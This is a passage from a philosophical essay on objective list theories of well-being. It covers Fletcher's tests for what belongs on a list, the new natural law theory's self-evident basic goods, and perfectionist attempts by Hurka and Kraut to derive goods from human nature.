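Fletcher thinks the truth in the arbitrariness objection is that it is hard to discover what should be on the list. Rice argues that list theorists can arrive at a fairly determinate list, and he supports the goods on his own list by appeal to people's considered judgements. Fletcher offers two tests, which also rely on our judgements but specify more exactly what to judge.

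Fletcher uses much the same comparison as Hooker to test whether the list is missing something. We imagine two people with the same goods in the same amounts, then add an unlisted candidate, such as autonomy, to one life. If they are no longer equally well off, we have some evidence that autonomy belongs on the list.

To find out whether the list includes something it shouldn't, we start from the items already on it.

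1. Imagine two people who have the same goods from the list, except that one of them has friendship, or more of it, and the other does not.
2. Ask whether they are equally well off. If they are, we have some evidence that friendship should come off the list.

The method is older than Fletcher's list. In 1930 W. D. Ross asked his readers to compare two states of the universe with equal amounts of pleasure, one in which everybody is thoroughly virtuous and one in which everybody is vicious. He thought the first was clearly better, and concluded that virtue is good in itself. Heathwood notes that Ross was asking what makes the world good, not what is good for a person. This difference matters a great deal when we apply the method to virtue.

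Fletcher describes his tests but does not apply them to all six of his goods. Achievement looks like the easiest one to try. Two mathematicians each spend ten years on a conjecture, and each dies believing that she has proved it. One proof is sound, and the other contains a mistake that nobody ever notices. The two women are equally happy and have equally good friends. If life still went better for the woman whose proof is sound, it seems that achievement should stay on the list.

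However, the first mathematician knew that the conjecture was true, while the second only thought she knew. Knowledge isn't on Fletcher's list, so the two lives count as matched by his standards, but knowledge might be what makes one life better. We can repair the example. Two researchers each develop a vaccine and die before anyone has looked at the trial results. One vaccine works and the other doesn't. Neither researcher knew whether hers worked, so if one of them had the better life, knowledge wasn't the reason. But we could only make this repair because we had thought of knowledge as a possible good. If a list is incomplete, two lives that match in every listed good may still differ in an unlisted one, and we will then credit the wrong good for the difference in well-being.

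The other items raise their own difficulties.

- **Friendship.** We might compare a woman who has real friends with one whose friends are only pretending. But the second woman has also been deceived, which may be bad for her in itself. Fletcher says that his list covers only the positive half of well-being, so it gives us no help in keeping bads like this out of the comparison. It is better to compare someone who has friends with an equally cheerful hermit. It also matters how many friends we start from. Adding a twenty-first friend to twenty might make no noticeable difference even if friendship is a basic good.
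- **Happiness and pleasure.** If being happy is just having more pleasure than pain, we can't take away someone's happiness and leave her pleasures and pains as they were, so we can't test one without the other, and there is no reason to list both. Happiness needs to be something else for Fletcher's purposes. Heathwood mentions the view that it is satisfaction with one's life as a whole, and this would allow a test. Two people could have equal pleasure although only one of them was satisfied with how her life had gone.
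- **Self-respect.** The natural test case is a contented man who thinks his own wishes matter less than everyone else's. He may well seem worse off than an equally contented man who doesn't think this. But he probably also runs less of his own life, and autonomy is another good that Fletcher hasn't listed.
- **Virtue.** Suppose that two people have equal shares of the other five goods, and one is kind and the other cruel. Most of us will say that the kind person had the better life, but we may mean that she was a better person or that the world was better for having her in it. The test requires a judgement about which life was better for the one who lived it, and that is where Hooker and Fletcher disagree.

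Reichlin also leaves virtue off his list, on the grounds that it too often goes unrewarded by happiness. That may be true, but the test excludes this reason because it is meant to show what virtue adds when the two people are equally happy. A list theorist who thinks virtue adds something doesn't need it to bring happiness as well.

### Knowledge and double-counting

Fletcher doesn't treat the result of either test as final. If a candidate good seems to make a difference, he can still resist adding it to the list by showing that something already listed accounts for the difference, or by explaining our judgement away. He might suggest, for example, that the candidate's usefulness as a means has distracted us.

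He uses knowledge to illustrate the first way. He suggests that when knowledge seems good for someone, she actually benefits from succeeding in an intellectual aim, which is an achievement, or from exercising an intellectual virtue. A list that included achievement, virtue and knowledge would count the same benefit twice.

We can test this with a piece of knowledge that involves neither achievement nor virtue. Suppose a hospital sends Mei and Nora home as babies with the wrong parents, and nobody realises. At forty, Mei learns about it by chance from a letter. She has never wondered about her origins, so she hasn't succeeded in any aim, and opening the letter took no intellectual virtue. She stays as happy as before and as close to the people who raised her. Nora's life is the same except that she never finds out. If Mei is better off for knowing, Fletcher is wrong to leave knowledge off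 his list. If the two women are equally well off, the case supports him, though perhaps only about this sort of knowledge.

It is hard to be confident either way. Some people will feel that a life is better when one isn't mistaken about something so basic, and others will feel that the letter made no difference to how well Mei's life went. Hooker and Rice restrict the good to important or meaningful knowledge, so someone who sees no benefit to Mei can say that the fact she learned wasn't important enough. But then we need to know what makes a fact important, and the answer shouldn't just be that it is good for people to know.

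The charge of double-counting also depends on which goods we accept first. Ross listed pleasure and knowledge but didn't list aesthetic enjoyment separately, because he took it to be a blend of pleasure and insight into the object that inspires it. Fletcher leaves knowledge off his list, so he can't account for the insight in Ross's way. He might say that appreciating a painting is an achievement, or he might have to add aesthetic appreciation, one of the candidates he says he hasn't tested. Two people could therefore avoid double-counting and make the same judgements about every pair of lives, yet reach different lists because they accepted different goods first.

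A hedonist can also use Fletcher's two ways of resisting. She can say that achievement seems good only because it usually brings pleasure, or that evolution would have favoured people who believed that achievement and friendship were valuable in themselves, whether or not they are. Heathwood mentions both arguments and warns monists to be careful with them, because they could debunk all judgements about value, including the hedonist's own judgement about pleasure. Fletcher has to be careful for the same reason. If knowledge can be dismissed because it usually accompanies achievement, the hedonist should be able to dismiss achievement because it usually accompanies pleasure. The defence of achievement rests on cases like the vaccine researchers, in which the pleasure is equal and the lives still seem unequal. It would be fair to test knowledge in the same way, with a case in which achievement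 is equal.

### How much agreement there is

All of this relies on judgements about imaginary lives, and as Reichlin notes, these are no real help to anyone who distrusts them. He replies to the charge of arbitrariness partly by pointing out how much the published lists overlap. If philosophers were choosing items on a whim, their lists would probably vary much more than they do.

The lists overlap considerably. Griffin, Hooker and Rice list the same five goods in slightly different words: pleasure, friendship or love, achievement, knowledge and autonomy. Hurka's 2011 list has virtue in place of autonomy. Reichlin's leaves out pleasure and adds health and aesthetic experience. He says that friendship, knowledge and achievement are on every list, though Fletcher leaves out knowledge. Still, all six philosophers include achievement and some kind of close relationship.

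The agreement among the six is some evidence that the method isn't hopeless, but it would be stronger evidence if they had worked independently. They have read each other's work and come from similar academic traditions. Their agreement is the best evidence on items they have argued about, and it is no evidence at all on items none of them has considered.

### Goods that nobody has proposed

Fletcher's removal test can only shorten a list, and his addition test, like Hooker's comparison, can only assess candidates that somebody has already proposed. Fletcher names autonomy, aesthetic appreciation, love and freedom as candidates he lacked the space to test. Readers can test these four themselves, but they would need another way to find further candidates.

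A comparison between two lives can reveal only the value of something that differs between them. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates argues that knowledge is the good, against Philebus, who says that pleasure is. Socrates and his companion Protarchus eventually agree that the best life needs both. Comparing a life of pure pleasure with a life of pure knowledge is a good way to find out whether each lacks what the other has. But the comparison can't reveal a third good that both lives lack, or that both have in equal measure.

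People sometimes come across a good by accident, when they compare two lives that match in every good they can name and one still seems worse, although nobody can say why. Some readers may have reacted to Nozick's experience machine like this, feeling that something was missing before they could say whether it was achievement, real friends or contact with reality. Such a reaction is a useful clue, but it depends on someone having described two lives that differ in the relevant respect. Lives can differ in so many respects that most of them will never come up in a philosopher's example, and a list of six goods gives no guidance about which to try next.

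## Basic goods as self-evident in new natural law theory

A list theorist who has no rule for what goes on her list still has to explain how she knows that anything belongs there. The new natural law theorists Germain Grisez, John Finnis and Joseph Boyle think that someone with the right experience can see that knowledge or friendship is worth having for its own sake, without inferring this from human nature, her desires or anything else. Tollefsen, in *The New Natural Law Theory*, describes their theory as a revival and revision of the natural law theory of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. In this tradition, "natural law" means the principles that human reason can discover about what is good and how to act.

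Finnis, a legal philosopher, gave the best-known statement of the view in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) and corrected parts of it in a long postscript to the second edition (2011). Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987) restated its foundations in *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*. The three agree so closely that a critical study, *Does the Grisez-Finnis-Boyle Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?*, calls them "the Grifinnboyle".

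*The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights* (2020) describes the basic goods as the starting points of all practical deliberation, and morality as the demand to choose reasonably among the options those goods open up. The goods themselves are not moral rules. In an example from Grisez and colleagues, someone takes a new novel from a library's reserve shelf and throws away the waiting list. Reading the novel is a real good for him, but he acts wrongly by pursuing it at the expense of everyone on the list.

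### Finnis's seven goods

Finnis named seven basic goods in 1980.

1. Life, which includes health and freedom from the pain of illness or injury.
2. Knowledge that one wants for its own sake, and not for what one can do with it.
3. Play, by which he means any performance that has no point beyond itself.
4. Aesthetic experience, whether one makes something beautiful or only looks at it.
5. Sociability, which runs from minimal peace with one's neighbours to full friendship.
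6. Practical reasonableness, or using one's intelligence to choose what to do and what sort of person to be, and then living accordingly.
7. Religion, or being in harmony with whatever ultimate source of order there may be.

Two of Hooker's goods, knowledge and friendship, are on this list, and a third, autonomy, resembles part of practical reasonableness. The most striking omission is pleasure. Finnis agrees with Nozick about the experience machine and concludes that pleasure is not the point of our lives. Grisez and colleagues treat enjoyment as part of other goods, not as something worth wanting by itself. On this view, a friendship without joy is incomplete but still good.

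Finnis denies that there is a single, objective ranking of the seven basic goods. Each can reasonably seem the most important when we focus on it. To someone who is drowning, play and scholarship seem optional, while a scholar may see staying alive mainly as a condition of doing her work. She can give knowledge priority in her own life, but Finnis would say that her choice makes it more important for her without showing that it was already more valuable.

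Grisez and colleagues connect this to the absence of any deeper principle. If we could measure friendship and knowledge on one scale, either they would be the same kind of good or both would be reducible to something prior, and neither would be a basic reason for acting. They conclude that the basic goods are incommensurable, meaning that no kind of good is as such better than another. A hedonist would accept the first part of this reasoning but conclude that friendship and knowledge aren't basic.

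### What "self-evident" means

Grisez and colleagues call a truth self-evident if a person can know it just by understanding it, without a middle term. A middle term links the subject and predicate of a conclusion. For example, "human" is the middle term when we infer that Socrates is mortal because he is human and all humans are mortal. Someone who comes to know that knowledge is worth having doesn't use a middle term. She may have to learn a good deal before she understands the claim, but she doesn't deduce it from what she has learned.

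Finnis holds that the value of knowledge is obvious to someone who has wondered about things, found answers, and realised that there are more questions to ask. A newborn baby has done none of this, so it does not know that knowledge is valuable. People can also act on a self-evident principle for years without putting it into words, and they may get it slightly wrong when they try.

Finnis does not rely on a feeling of certainty either. He compares the basic goods with principles of sound inquiry, such as that we should prefer theories that are simple and predict well, or keep trusting a method that has worked until we find a reason not to. We can't prove the rules of logic without using them, but nobody thinks this makes them arbitrary or that we accept them only because they feel right. We use such principles to decide which feelings of certainty to trust.

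The comparison shows that a principle can be reasonable without being derived from another, but it is less useful for deciding which principles are like this. Someone who rejected logic couldn't get far in any inquiry, while someone who sees no point in games could inquire, and live most of her life, without much trouble.

Finnis also rejects several easier ways of arguing that something is good. Even if every human being wanted knowledge, it wouldn't follow that knowledge is worth wanting. Socrates' devotion to it doesn't prove that it is good either, since we count him as having flourished partly because we already think wisdom is good. Finnis reports that all human societies value life, teach their children more than practical skills, know friendship and play, and have some form of religion. But he uses these findings only to remind readers of what people can find worthwhile, and each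 reader then has to ask what is worthwhile in itself.

These claims are about how we know that something is good, which is different from what makes it good. I can know without inference that I have a toothache, although a decayed tooth explains the ache. Similarly, someone could know directly that friendship benefits people even if there is an explanation of why it does. So if Finnis is right about self-evidence, he has answered the complaint that list theorists have no way of finding out what belongs on a list, but not yet the complaint that their theory contains too many unexplained facts. Fletcher's point that explanation stops somewhere concerns the second complaint, while Finnis's similar-sounding remark that derivation must come to an end concerns the first.

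### How a person comes to see that something is good

Finnis and his co-authors describe a process with several steps. Suppose a boy called Leo wonders how a clock works.

1. He feels an urge to find out. So far this is only a fact about him, like being hungry.
2. He takes the clock apart and discovers that his question has an answer. He now knows that knowledge is possible, which is still only a fact.
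3. He sees that finding out is worth doing, and not only because it will let him mend the clock. What he had known as a possibility he now sees as an opportunity.
4. He sees that this is true of more than clocks. There are countless other questions, and answers to them would be good for other people as well as for him.
5. He can now reason from what he has seen. In Finnis's own example, a reader thinks that it would be good to find out the truth about natural law, judges that a certain book would help, and decides to read it through "despite its tedium".

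The third step is the important one. Leo needed his curiosity and his discovery to take it, but they don't entail that knowledge is good. Grisez and colleagues call them data for an insight. They deny that the insight is an intuition in the sense of an insight unrelated to any data. Getting a joke is perhaps similar. You need to hear the words, know the language and have the right background, but you don't deduce that the joke is funny.

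The data are different for goods like peace and friendship. Grisez and colleagues think that people learn the value of harmony partly by having their plans frustrated, as when a quarrel ruins a holiday. Understanding of a basic good also deepens with practice. A scientist starts from the same principle as a curious child but has a much better idea of what knowing something can be like. An engaged couple can't tell exactly what their marriage will give them, and will find out only by keeping their commitment to each other.

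Finnis later doubted how much urges contribute. In 1980 he said that on Aquinas's view practical reasoning begins when one experiences one's nature "from the inside", in the form of inclinations. In his postscript he calls this inaccurate and misleading, and quotes Stephen Brock, who asks whether a child might understand what is good about marriage before feeling any urge towards it. It seems likely that a child could, since plenty of children can see that their parents have something worth having.

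Urges are an unreliable guide to what is good, because people also have urges to be cruel and to take more than their share. Finnis replies that cruelty needs explaining in a way that curiosity doesn't. Perhaps a bully torments others because it makes him feel real, in which case he is pursuing something like self-determination in a twisted form. Without some such explanation, Finnis finds the urge as baffling as a demand for a plate of mud for no reason, and most of us react to cruelty in much the same way. But we find curiosity intelligible because we already see that knowledge is good, so someone who doubted the value of knowledge couldn't settle the question by studying her urges.

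### The sceptic about knowledge

Finnis has an additional argument about knowledge. He distinguishes several ways in which a claim can defeat itself. "All propositions are false" entails its own falsity. Someone who sings "I am not singing" refutes himself by singing it, though he could have written it down and been right. "I do not exist" is consistent in itself but false whenever anyone asserts it in any form. Finnis calls claims of this last sort operationally self-refuting, and he thinks "knowledge is not a good" is one.

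The argument can be set out in four steps.

1. A sceptic seriously asserts that knowledge is not good in itself.
2. Anyone who seriously asserts something believes that it is worth asserting because it is true.
3. Anyone who believes this is committed to believing that truth is worth having.
4. The sceptic is therefore committed both to believing that truth is worth having and to denying it.

Finnis claims that nobody can consistently argue that knowledge isn't a basic good, but he doesn't claim that this proves that it is one. He admits that a sceptic can stay consistent by keeping quiet.

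The second and third steps are open to question. A doctor who tells a patient that his lump is harmless wouldn't say so unless it were true, but she thinks it worth saying because it will stop him worrying. Similarly, a sceptic may tell a miserable graduate student that knowledge isn't good in itself because she believes it and hopes he will go home and sleep. She is committed to thinking that this truth is useful to him, but she can still deny that any truth is good apart from its uses.

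Finnis would say that the sceptic has to think her claim worth making as a truth, and not just as something useful. But it isn't clear that everyone who makes a serious assertion thinks this. Replying to objections from Matthew Kramer, Finnis later suggested that the argument can appeal to the facts given whenever someone asserts something, instead of to the sceptic's implicit commitments. This works well against "I do not exist", since an assertion requires someone to make it, but it is much less obvious that this person must value truth for its own sake.

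Even if the argument succeeds, it may not establish anything about well-being, because someone could think that truth is always worth stating in a serious discussion and still judge that Mei was no better off for learning of the hospital's mistake.

Finnis grants that the argument isn't available for his other goods, since asserting that play is worthless isn't a form of play, and rejecting religion isn't a form of worship. He says in the postscript that the argument still matters to these goods, because a sceptic can't dismiss all values once there is one that nobody can coherently deny. This works against a sceptic who thinks that no claim about value could be true, but not against a hedonist who calls a list arbitrary. She already accepts that pleasure is good and doubts the rest, and she could accept knowledge as a second good without becoming any more inclined to accept play.

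Grisez and colleagues defend the other goods less directly. They ask people why they are doing something, and keep asking until they get no further reason. They also try to show that rejecting an item has unacceptable consequences. For example, they argue that anyone who thinks life is valuable only as a means must regard a person as separate from her living body, a view they consider indefensible. This argument seems too quick, because someone can believe that she is a living body and still think that ten years in an irreversible coma would do her no good.

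### Changes to the list and the claim that it is complete

People want many things that aren't among Finnis's seven basic goods. He suggests that each will turn out, on analysis, to be a way, or a combination of ways, of pursuing one or more of the seven. Courage and generosity, for instance, are ways of pursuing basic goods rather than additional basic goods. Someone who cares intelligently about her reputation cares about truth, harmony with other people and really living by her own judgements. Finnis says that the number seven has no special significance and that readers needn't accept his list exactly as it stands, but it seems to him that these are all the basic purposes of human action.

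Grisez and colleagues exclude other candidates in a similar way. They regard wealth and winning as means to other things. Self-respect, which Fletcher lists as a basic good, is in their view a person's satisfaction with how he is doing in other respects. They say an alcoholic who has lost his self-respect can regain it only by regaining his health and moral integrity.

The list has changed since 1980. The last column below gives the version from an essay of 1997 that Finnis endorses in his postscript.

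| Finnis, 1980 | Grisez and colleagues, 1987 | Finnis, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Life, health and safety | Bodily life |
| Knowledge | Knowledge and aesthetic experience | Knowledge, including aesthetic appreciation |
| Aesthetic experience | Joined to knowledge | Joined to knowledge |
| Play | Excellence in work and play | Skilful performance in work and play |
| Sociability | Harmony between people | Friendship |
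| Practical reasonableness | Two goods: inner peace, and consistency between judgement, choice and conduct | Practical reasonableness |
| Religion | Harmony with God, the gods or another more-than-human source of meaning | Harmony with the ultimate source of reality |
| Absent | Absent | Marriage |

Each version of the list has seven basic goods. *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory*, published by NLNRAC, an online resource on the natural law tradition, gives essentially the latest version, so marriage now seems to be a settled part of the theory.

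Some of these changes only affect labels, but two cast doubt on the method. In 1980 Finnis considered whether having children was a separate basic good and decided that it wasn't. He said that people who want to bear a child are pursuing life "in its transmission", and that people who bring one up are also pursuing sociability and truth. He later thought that the union of a man and a woman in marriage has a point of its own that can't be reduced to friendship or to passing on life. By his later standards, he had mistaken a basic good for a combination of others. The second change was in the opposite direction, because he had said in 1980 that none of the seven basic goods was merely an aspect of another, but later decided that aesthetic appreciation is a kind of knowledge.

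These revisions are compatible with the claim that the goods are self-evident, because Finnis had allowed that people can describe a self-evident good inaccurately. They do count against the claim that the list is complete, which was never supposed to be self-evident and depends on how well someone has sorted many human purposes into groups. Finnis and his colleagues had thought carefully about these purposes, yet he was still publishing lists without marriage in 1992, twelve years after the book came out.

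The idea of a combination also makes the claim too easy to defend. If someone proposed a new good, such as being at home in a landscape, we could describe it as a mixture of aesthetic experience, knowledge and harmony with a larger order. That description might be correct, or it might repeat Finnis's mistake about marriage. His only test for whether a combination has a point of its own is to examine it again.

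### Whether the goods need a basis in human nature

Some of the theory's sharpest critics also admire Aquinas. Henry Veatch, Ralph McInerny and Anthony Lisska all suspected that Finnis had kept Aquinas's goods but dropped the reason for believing in them. Veatch thought that we can infer the human good from facts about human function. In *The Principles of Natural Law*, McInerny responded to the reading of Aquinas that Finnis had taken over from Grisez, and objected to how sharply both separate facts from values. Lisska argued in *Aquinas's Theory of Natural Law* (1996) that a natural law theory must be founded on an account of human nature.

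Finnis first replies that, as a matter of logic, premises entail a conclusion about what is good only if at least one of them is already about what is good or ought to be. Grisez and colleagues note that we can infer from "this is what an honest person would do" that one ought to do it, but only because the word "honest" already contains the standard. Finnis adds that Veatch defends particular judgements about the human good by appealing to his readers' sense of what is desirable, not to facts about function.

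In the second reply, Grisez and colleagues agree that human nature grounds every possible form of human fulfilment. They deny only that we have to know about our nature before we can recognise those forms of fulfilment. According to Finnis, we learn a thing's nature from its capacities, its capacities from its activities, and its activities from the objects at which they aim. To discover that an organ is an eye, for example, we have to find out that the animal sees with it, and we understand seeing by reference to the things an animal can see. Likewise, we learn that human beings are by nature inquirers from the fact that they inquire, and we can't understand inquiry unless we understand why someone might want the truth.

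This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that people need a theory of human nature before they can know that friendship is good, since people knew it long before there were such theories. But it also means that the new natural lawyers differ from Fletcher's hedonist, who thinks that nothing explains why pleasure benefits us. They believe that something about human beings makes friendship beneficial, though that isn't how they know it is beneficial. In Frugé's terms, they can accept that human nature is the connection.

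The 1987 article arranges its list by aspects of human nature. Life is good for us as living things, knowledge is good for us as rational beings, and skilled work and play are good for us as beings who are both rational and animal. The forms of harmony are good for us as beings who make choices. Grisez, Boyle and Finnis would say that they found the goods first and noticed the pattern afterwards. But if the pattern is real, it is hard to see why we shouldn't use it to check the list.

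Mark Murphy's position in *Natural Law and Practical Rationality* (2001) allows for this kind of check. He agrees with Finnis that we don't derive our knowledge of the goods from a theory of human nature, but he doesn't think practical insight is its only source. A biologist or philosopher may judge that knowledge is part of human flourishing, and a person deciding what to do may judge that knowledge is worth pursuing. Murphy holds that neither judgement follows from the other, but that the same fact makes both true. If the two kinds of judgement conflict, at least one is wrong, and we should re-examine both.

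Murphy and Finnis differ less in practice than they seem to. Grisez and colleagues also say that psychology and anthropology support their list, and that a better theoretical understanding of health or knowledge improves our grasp of why it is good. But they present this as a defence of principles that people already know. For Murphy, a good account of human flourishing could give us a reason to add an item that nobody had thought worthwhile, or to drop one that seemed self-evident. That depends on whether anyone can describe human flourishing without relying on the practical judgements that the description is supposed to check.

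### Disagreement about religion and marriage

Of the basic goods, outsiders are probably most likely to reject religion and marriage. *The Togetherness of Seven Basic Goods and Bads* notes that Finnis's writings on sexuality have attracted intense criticism, and Finnis admits in his postscript that many people doubt that marriage is a basic good. If a thing's value is self-evident to people with the relevant experience, those people should mostly agree about it. Lack of experience doesn't fully explain the doubts, since many atheists grew up in religious families, and many people who think that marriage is only one kind of friendship are married.

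The dispute about religion is partly about whether the order of the world has a source. Finnis suggests that it is important to think reasonably about where that order comes from, even if one concludes that it comes from nowhere. An atheist can agree, but she may feel she has only endorsed knowing the truth and living by it, and knowledge and practical reasonableness are already on the list. Religion adds harmony with the source of the order, which the atheist thinks does not exist. In *Natural Law, God, Religion, and Human Fulfillment* (2001), Grisez tries to show how the principles of practical reason themselves manifest God and give rise to religion.

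An atheist might still accept that harmony with God would be good if God existed, just as an only child might accept that closeness to a brother would be good if he had one. In that case she and Finnis disagree about whether God exists, and Finnis doesn't claim that God's existence is self-evident. This weakens the argument from disagreement. It also makes it harder to justify listing religion separately, because if the source of the world is a person, then harmony with it looks rather like friendship.

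Marriage is a harder case for Finnis, since nobody doubts that there are marriages. His best reply is that his critics don't deny what is self-evident. Nearly everyone who has seen a good marriage close up thinks that the couple have something worth having for its own sake. People disagree about how to describe it. They dispute whether it is a distinct good or a friendship combined with a family, and whether two women can share in it, which Finnis's definition rules out. He has always said that people can grasp a good and still describe it badly, and some of those who disagree on these questions must be doing that.

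This seems to me the right thing for a new natural lawyer to say, but it defends much less than the whole list. Murphy is very sympathetic to the tradition, yet marriage isn't among his nine basic goods. He and Finnis might see equally clearly that a couple's life together is good for them. To decide whether marriage should have its own entry, they would have to argue about whether friendship and raising children already account for everything good about it, much as Fletcher and his critics argue about whether achievement accounts for the value of knowledge.

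## Deriving goods from human nature

Perfectionists try to derive a list of goods from an account of human nature. If this succeeds, it could give list theorists a way to identify goods that nobody has proposed, which Fletcher's tests can't do.

Von Kriegstein (2024), in *Perfection and Success*, follows Dale Dorsey in dividing the method into three steps.

1. State the principle: if a person develops and exercises a capacity that is central to human nature, that is good for her.
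2. Say which capacities are central, and why.
3. Say what it is to develop and exercise each of them.

If perfectionists want the list to follow from facts about human nature, their second and third steps can't rely on judgements about what is good. George Sher, a perfectionist, admits that he would be arguing in a circle if he said both that an activity is valuable because it exercises a fundamental capacity and that the capacity is fundamental because exercising it is valuable.

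### Aristotle's function argument

The method goes back to an argument in the first book of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. A flute player's function is to play the flute, and a good flute player plays it well. Shoemakers, eyes and hands also have functions. Aristotle thinks it would be strange if human beings had none, so he looks for an activity that is unique to humans. He rules out taking in food and growing, which plants also do, and perceiving, which horses and oxen also do. This leaves activity guided by reason. He concludes that the human good is to engage in this activity excellently over a complete life.

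If only one activity is unique to humans, the list of goods may be very short. Heathwood mentions a reading of Aristotle on which the best life is one of contemplation, because the ability to contemplate is central to human nature.

The argument also has a gap between being a good human and having a life that is good for you. A flute player may play superbly while hating every concert and ruining her wrists. Her function determines what makes her a good flute player, but it doesn't settle whether playing well is good for her. Similarly, someone could be an excellent example of a human being without having a life that is good for him. Perfectionists need the principle in the first step to close this gap, and they can't derive it from the facts about our function.

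### Hurka's three perfections

In *Perfectionism*, Hurka (1993) identifies human nature with the properties that are essential to humans and conditioned on their being living things, rather than with the properties peculiar to humans. A property is essential to humans if nothing could be human without it. Being identical to oneself is essential in this sense, but the second condition excludes it because things that aren't alive, such as stones, are also identical to themselves. Critics, most influentially Philip Kitcher, doubt that the definition picks out the right features.

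In his chapter summaries on PhilPeople, Hurka claims that two things meet the definition. Humans essentially have bodies with circulatory, digestive and other systems. When these work well a person is healthy, and when they work better still she is capable of athletic excellence. Humans are also essentially rational, both in what they believe and in what they intend. Hurka therefore counts three perfections: physical, theoretical and practical.

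Hurka connects theoretical perfection to knowledge by explaining what it is to exercise theoretical rationality to a high degree. This depends on how many justified true beliefs a person has and on the quality of those beliefs, so someone who does well by this standard knows a lot. He treats practical perfection similarly, with intentions in place of beliefs, so someone who succeeds in many high-quality intentions has achieved a lot.

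Hurka measures the quality of a belief or aim by its form, without judging the value of its subject matter. He considers its extent, meaning how much it covers in space, time and number of objects, and how far it organises other beliefs or aims beneath it. Newton's law of gravitation covers every body in the universe and helps to explain the tides, the orbits of the planets and the fall of an apple. The number of blades of grass in a park square covers very little and explains almost nothing. Parfit's grass-counter would therefore have more theoretical perfection if he took up applied mathematics, whatever he prefers. Hurka can reach this result without putting mathematics on a list of goods or declaring that grass isn't worth counting.

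The measures also apply to aims. Hooker borrows Hurka's claim that extended and difficult achievements matter more than narrow and easy ones. Finnis lists play as a basic good and does not derive it from anything more basic, but Hurka argued in *Games and the Good* (2006) that games have value partly because they make success difficult. A chess player's goal of trapping a wooden king is trivial, but pursuing it requires a long plan with many smaller plans inside it.

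Friendship is harder to derive. Hurka connects extent and organisation to cooperation and mutual love, and this works well for a couple who have raised children and run a bakery together for thirty years. But suppose Ana and her friend mostly sit on a bench in the evening and say very little. Their aims are neither far-reaching nor complicated, yet it is hard to believe that their friendship is worth much less to them than the bakers' is.

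Measures that ignore subject matter can also give a high score to a brilliantly organised fraud. Hurka accepts that a person's perfection need not involve treating others well. He can still condemn the fraud, because he thinks we should care as much about other people's perfection as about our own, and the victims may lose more than the swindler gains. But he must accept that the swindler's own life contains a good deal of practical perfection.

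### Whether success follows from human nature

Von Kriegstein argues that perfectionists don't explain even knowledge and achievement, the goods they are supposed to explain best. If the two vaccine researchers discussed earlier reasoned equally well and worked equally hard, they exercised their capacities equally, so perfectionists seem to have no reason to say that the one who succeeded had the better life. The same goes for two people who weigh their evidence equally carefully, when one of them ends up with a false belief because the evidence was misleading.

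In reply to a similar objection, Hurka argues that human beings are essentially situated in a world, so successful relations with it are part of perfecting their nature. Von Kriegstein answers that being situated isn't something we can develop or exercise. The researcher who failed was also no less situated in the world than her colleague.

Sher has a better reply, which is that many of our capacities have goals built into them. Theoretical reason, for example, aims at truth, since we can hardly wonder about something without wondering what is true. If what counts is exercising a capacity successfully, a false belief falls short however carefully someone arrived at it. Gwen Bradford similarly distinguishes a capacity from the activity of using it and from the output of that activity. She counts good outputs, such as knowledge and achievement, as goods in their own right.

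Von Kriegstein doubts that having an aim makes success part of exercising a capacity well. He describes two equally strong applicants to the same university in successive years. The first is admitted, and the second is rejected only because the university has set aside unusually many places for rowers that year. Both women were trying to get in, but it would be odd to say that the first had exercised her capacities more fully.

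He seems right that Sher and Bradford add something to the original principle. They can reasonably say that a capacity for finding out the truth is fulfilled only when we find it. But the researcher who failed did everything rationally required of her, so one could just as reasonably say that her capacity was fulfilled. We may be drawn to the first description because we already think that success is better for people than failure. A perfectionist who chooses it for that reason has used the list to adjust the theory, and shouldn't then count the fit between them as evidence for the theory. Von Kriegstein allows that the adjustment is legitimate for someone with independent grounds for believing the principle.

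### The good life and well-being

Hurka doesn't claim that perfection is good *for* anyone. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, describes his view as a theory of the objectively good life, not of well-being. He distrusts the notion of "good for", and his moral theory doesn't need it. According to *Consequentialist Perfectionism* (Haji 2010), that theory holds that developing the properties that constitute human nature is intrinsically good, and that we should promote the greatest development of the nature of all humans.

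Von Kriegstein treats the view as a theory of well-being anyway, because Hurka is interested in the same questions as well-being theorists. This does no harm when comparing lists, but anyone who adopts Hurka's derivation as an account of well-being makes a claim that Hurka doesn't. A mathematician might solve one great problem after another and be lonely and wretched throughout. We might call hers a great life and be glad that someone lived it, while hoping that nobody we love has one like it. Daniel Haybron argues in *Well-Being and Virtue* that much of perfectionism's appeal comes from failing to distinguish these two judgements.

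### Kraut's developmental account

In *What is Good and Why*, Kraut (2007) offers a theory of what is good for people and extends it to every living thing. He holds that the good of a complex organism consists in developing and exercising its natural powers. An oak does well by growing to its full size, and a child does well by learning to walk and talk and by coming to feel affection and enjoy what she sees and hears.

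According to Kraut, a flourishing human being has, develops and enjoys using cognitive, affective, sensory, social and physical powers. His theory therefore includes several goods that Hurka's can account for only indirectly or not at all. Looking at a sunset exercises the senses, even for someone who knows no optics and has no plan, and loving someone exercises the emotions. Kraut also discusses sexual flourishing. He can say that Ana's evenings on the bench are good for her because she is using her emotional and social powers, however few plans she and her friend have made.

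Kraut holds that nothing benefits a person unless she enjoys it, so studying organic chemistry would do nothing for the carpenter who finds it hollow. His woodwork and softball, however, use his physical, cognitive and social powers in ways that he likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* makes the related point that perfectionists in general can recommend different lives to people with different talents and temperaments, since people may do best by developing different parts of the same nature.

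But it isn't clear that the enjoyment condition comes from human nature. Sobel (2010), in *The Limits of the Explanatory Power of Developmentalism*, points out that Kraut argues for it before he introduces his theory of flourishing. An oak enjoys nothing, so the comparison with other living things doesn't support the condition. Kraut seems to have supplemented perfectionism with something like the condition in Parfit's combined theory.

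Kraut's treatment of faked love is closer to a real derivation. Suppose a man's partner only pretends to love him, and does it so well that he never finds out. Kraut compares this to imagining that you are exercising, which doesn't develop your muscles, and concludes that the man's relevant powers don't develop either. Sobel replies that after years with such a partner, the man might be much better at living with the next one, who really does love him. If so, his powers have developed, and we need another explanation of what he missed. This is much like the difficulty about the vaccines, because the man did his part as well as anyone could and what went wrong was outside him.

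Kraut says that when we organise our beliefs about what is good, we notice that they fall into a pattern, and that the idea of a power waiting to be developed makes sense of it. He doesn't claim that whatever nature gives us must be good. Sobel's general worry is that "power" is vague enough to fit almost any pattern. Even a desire theorist could say that forming preferences and trying to satisfy them is one of our powers.

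### Perfectionism behind the other theories

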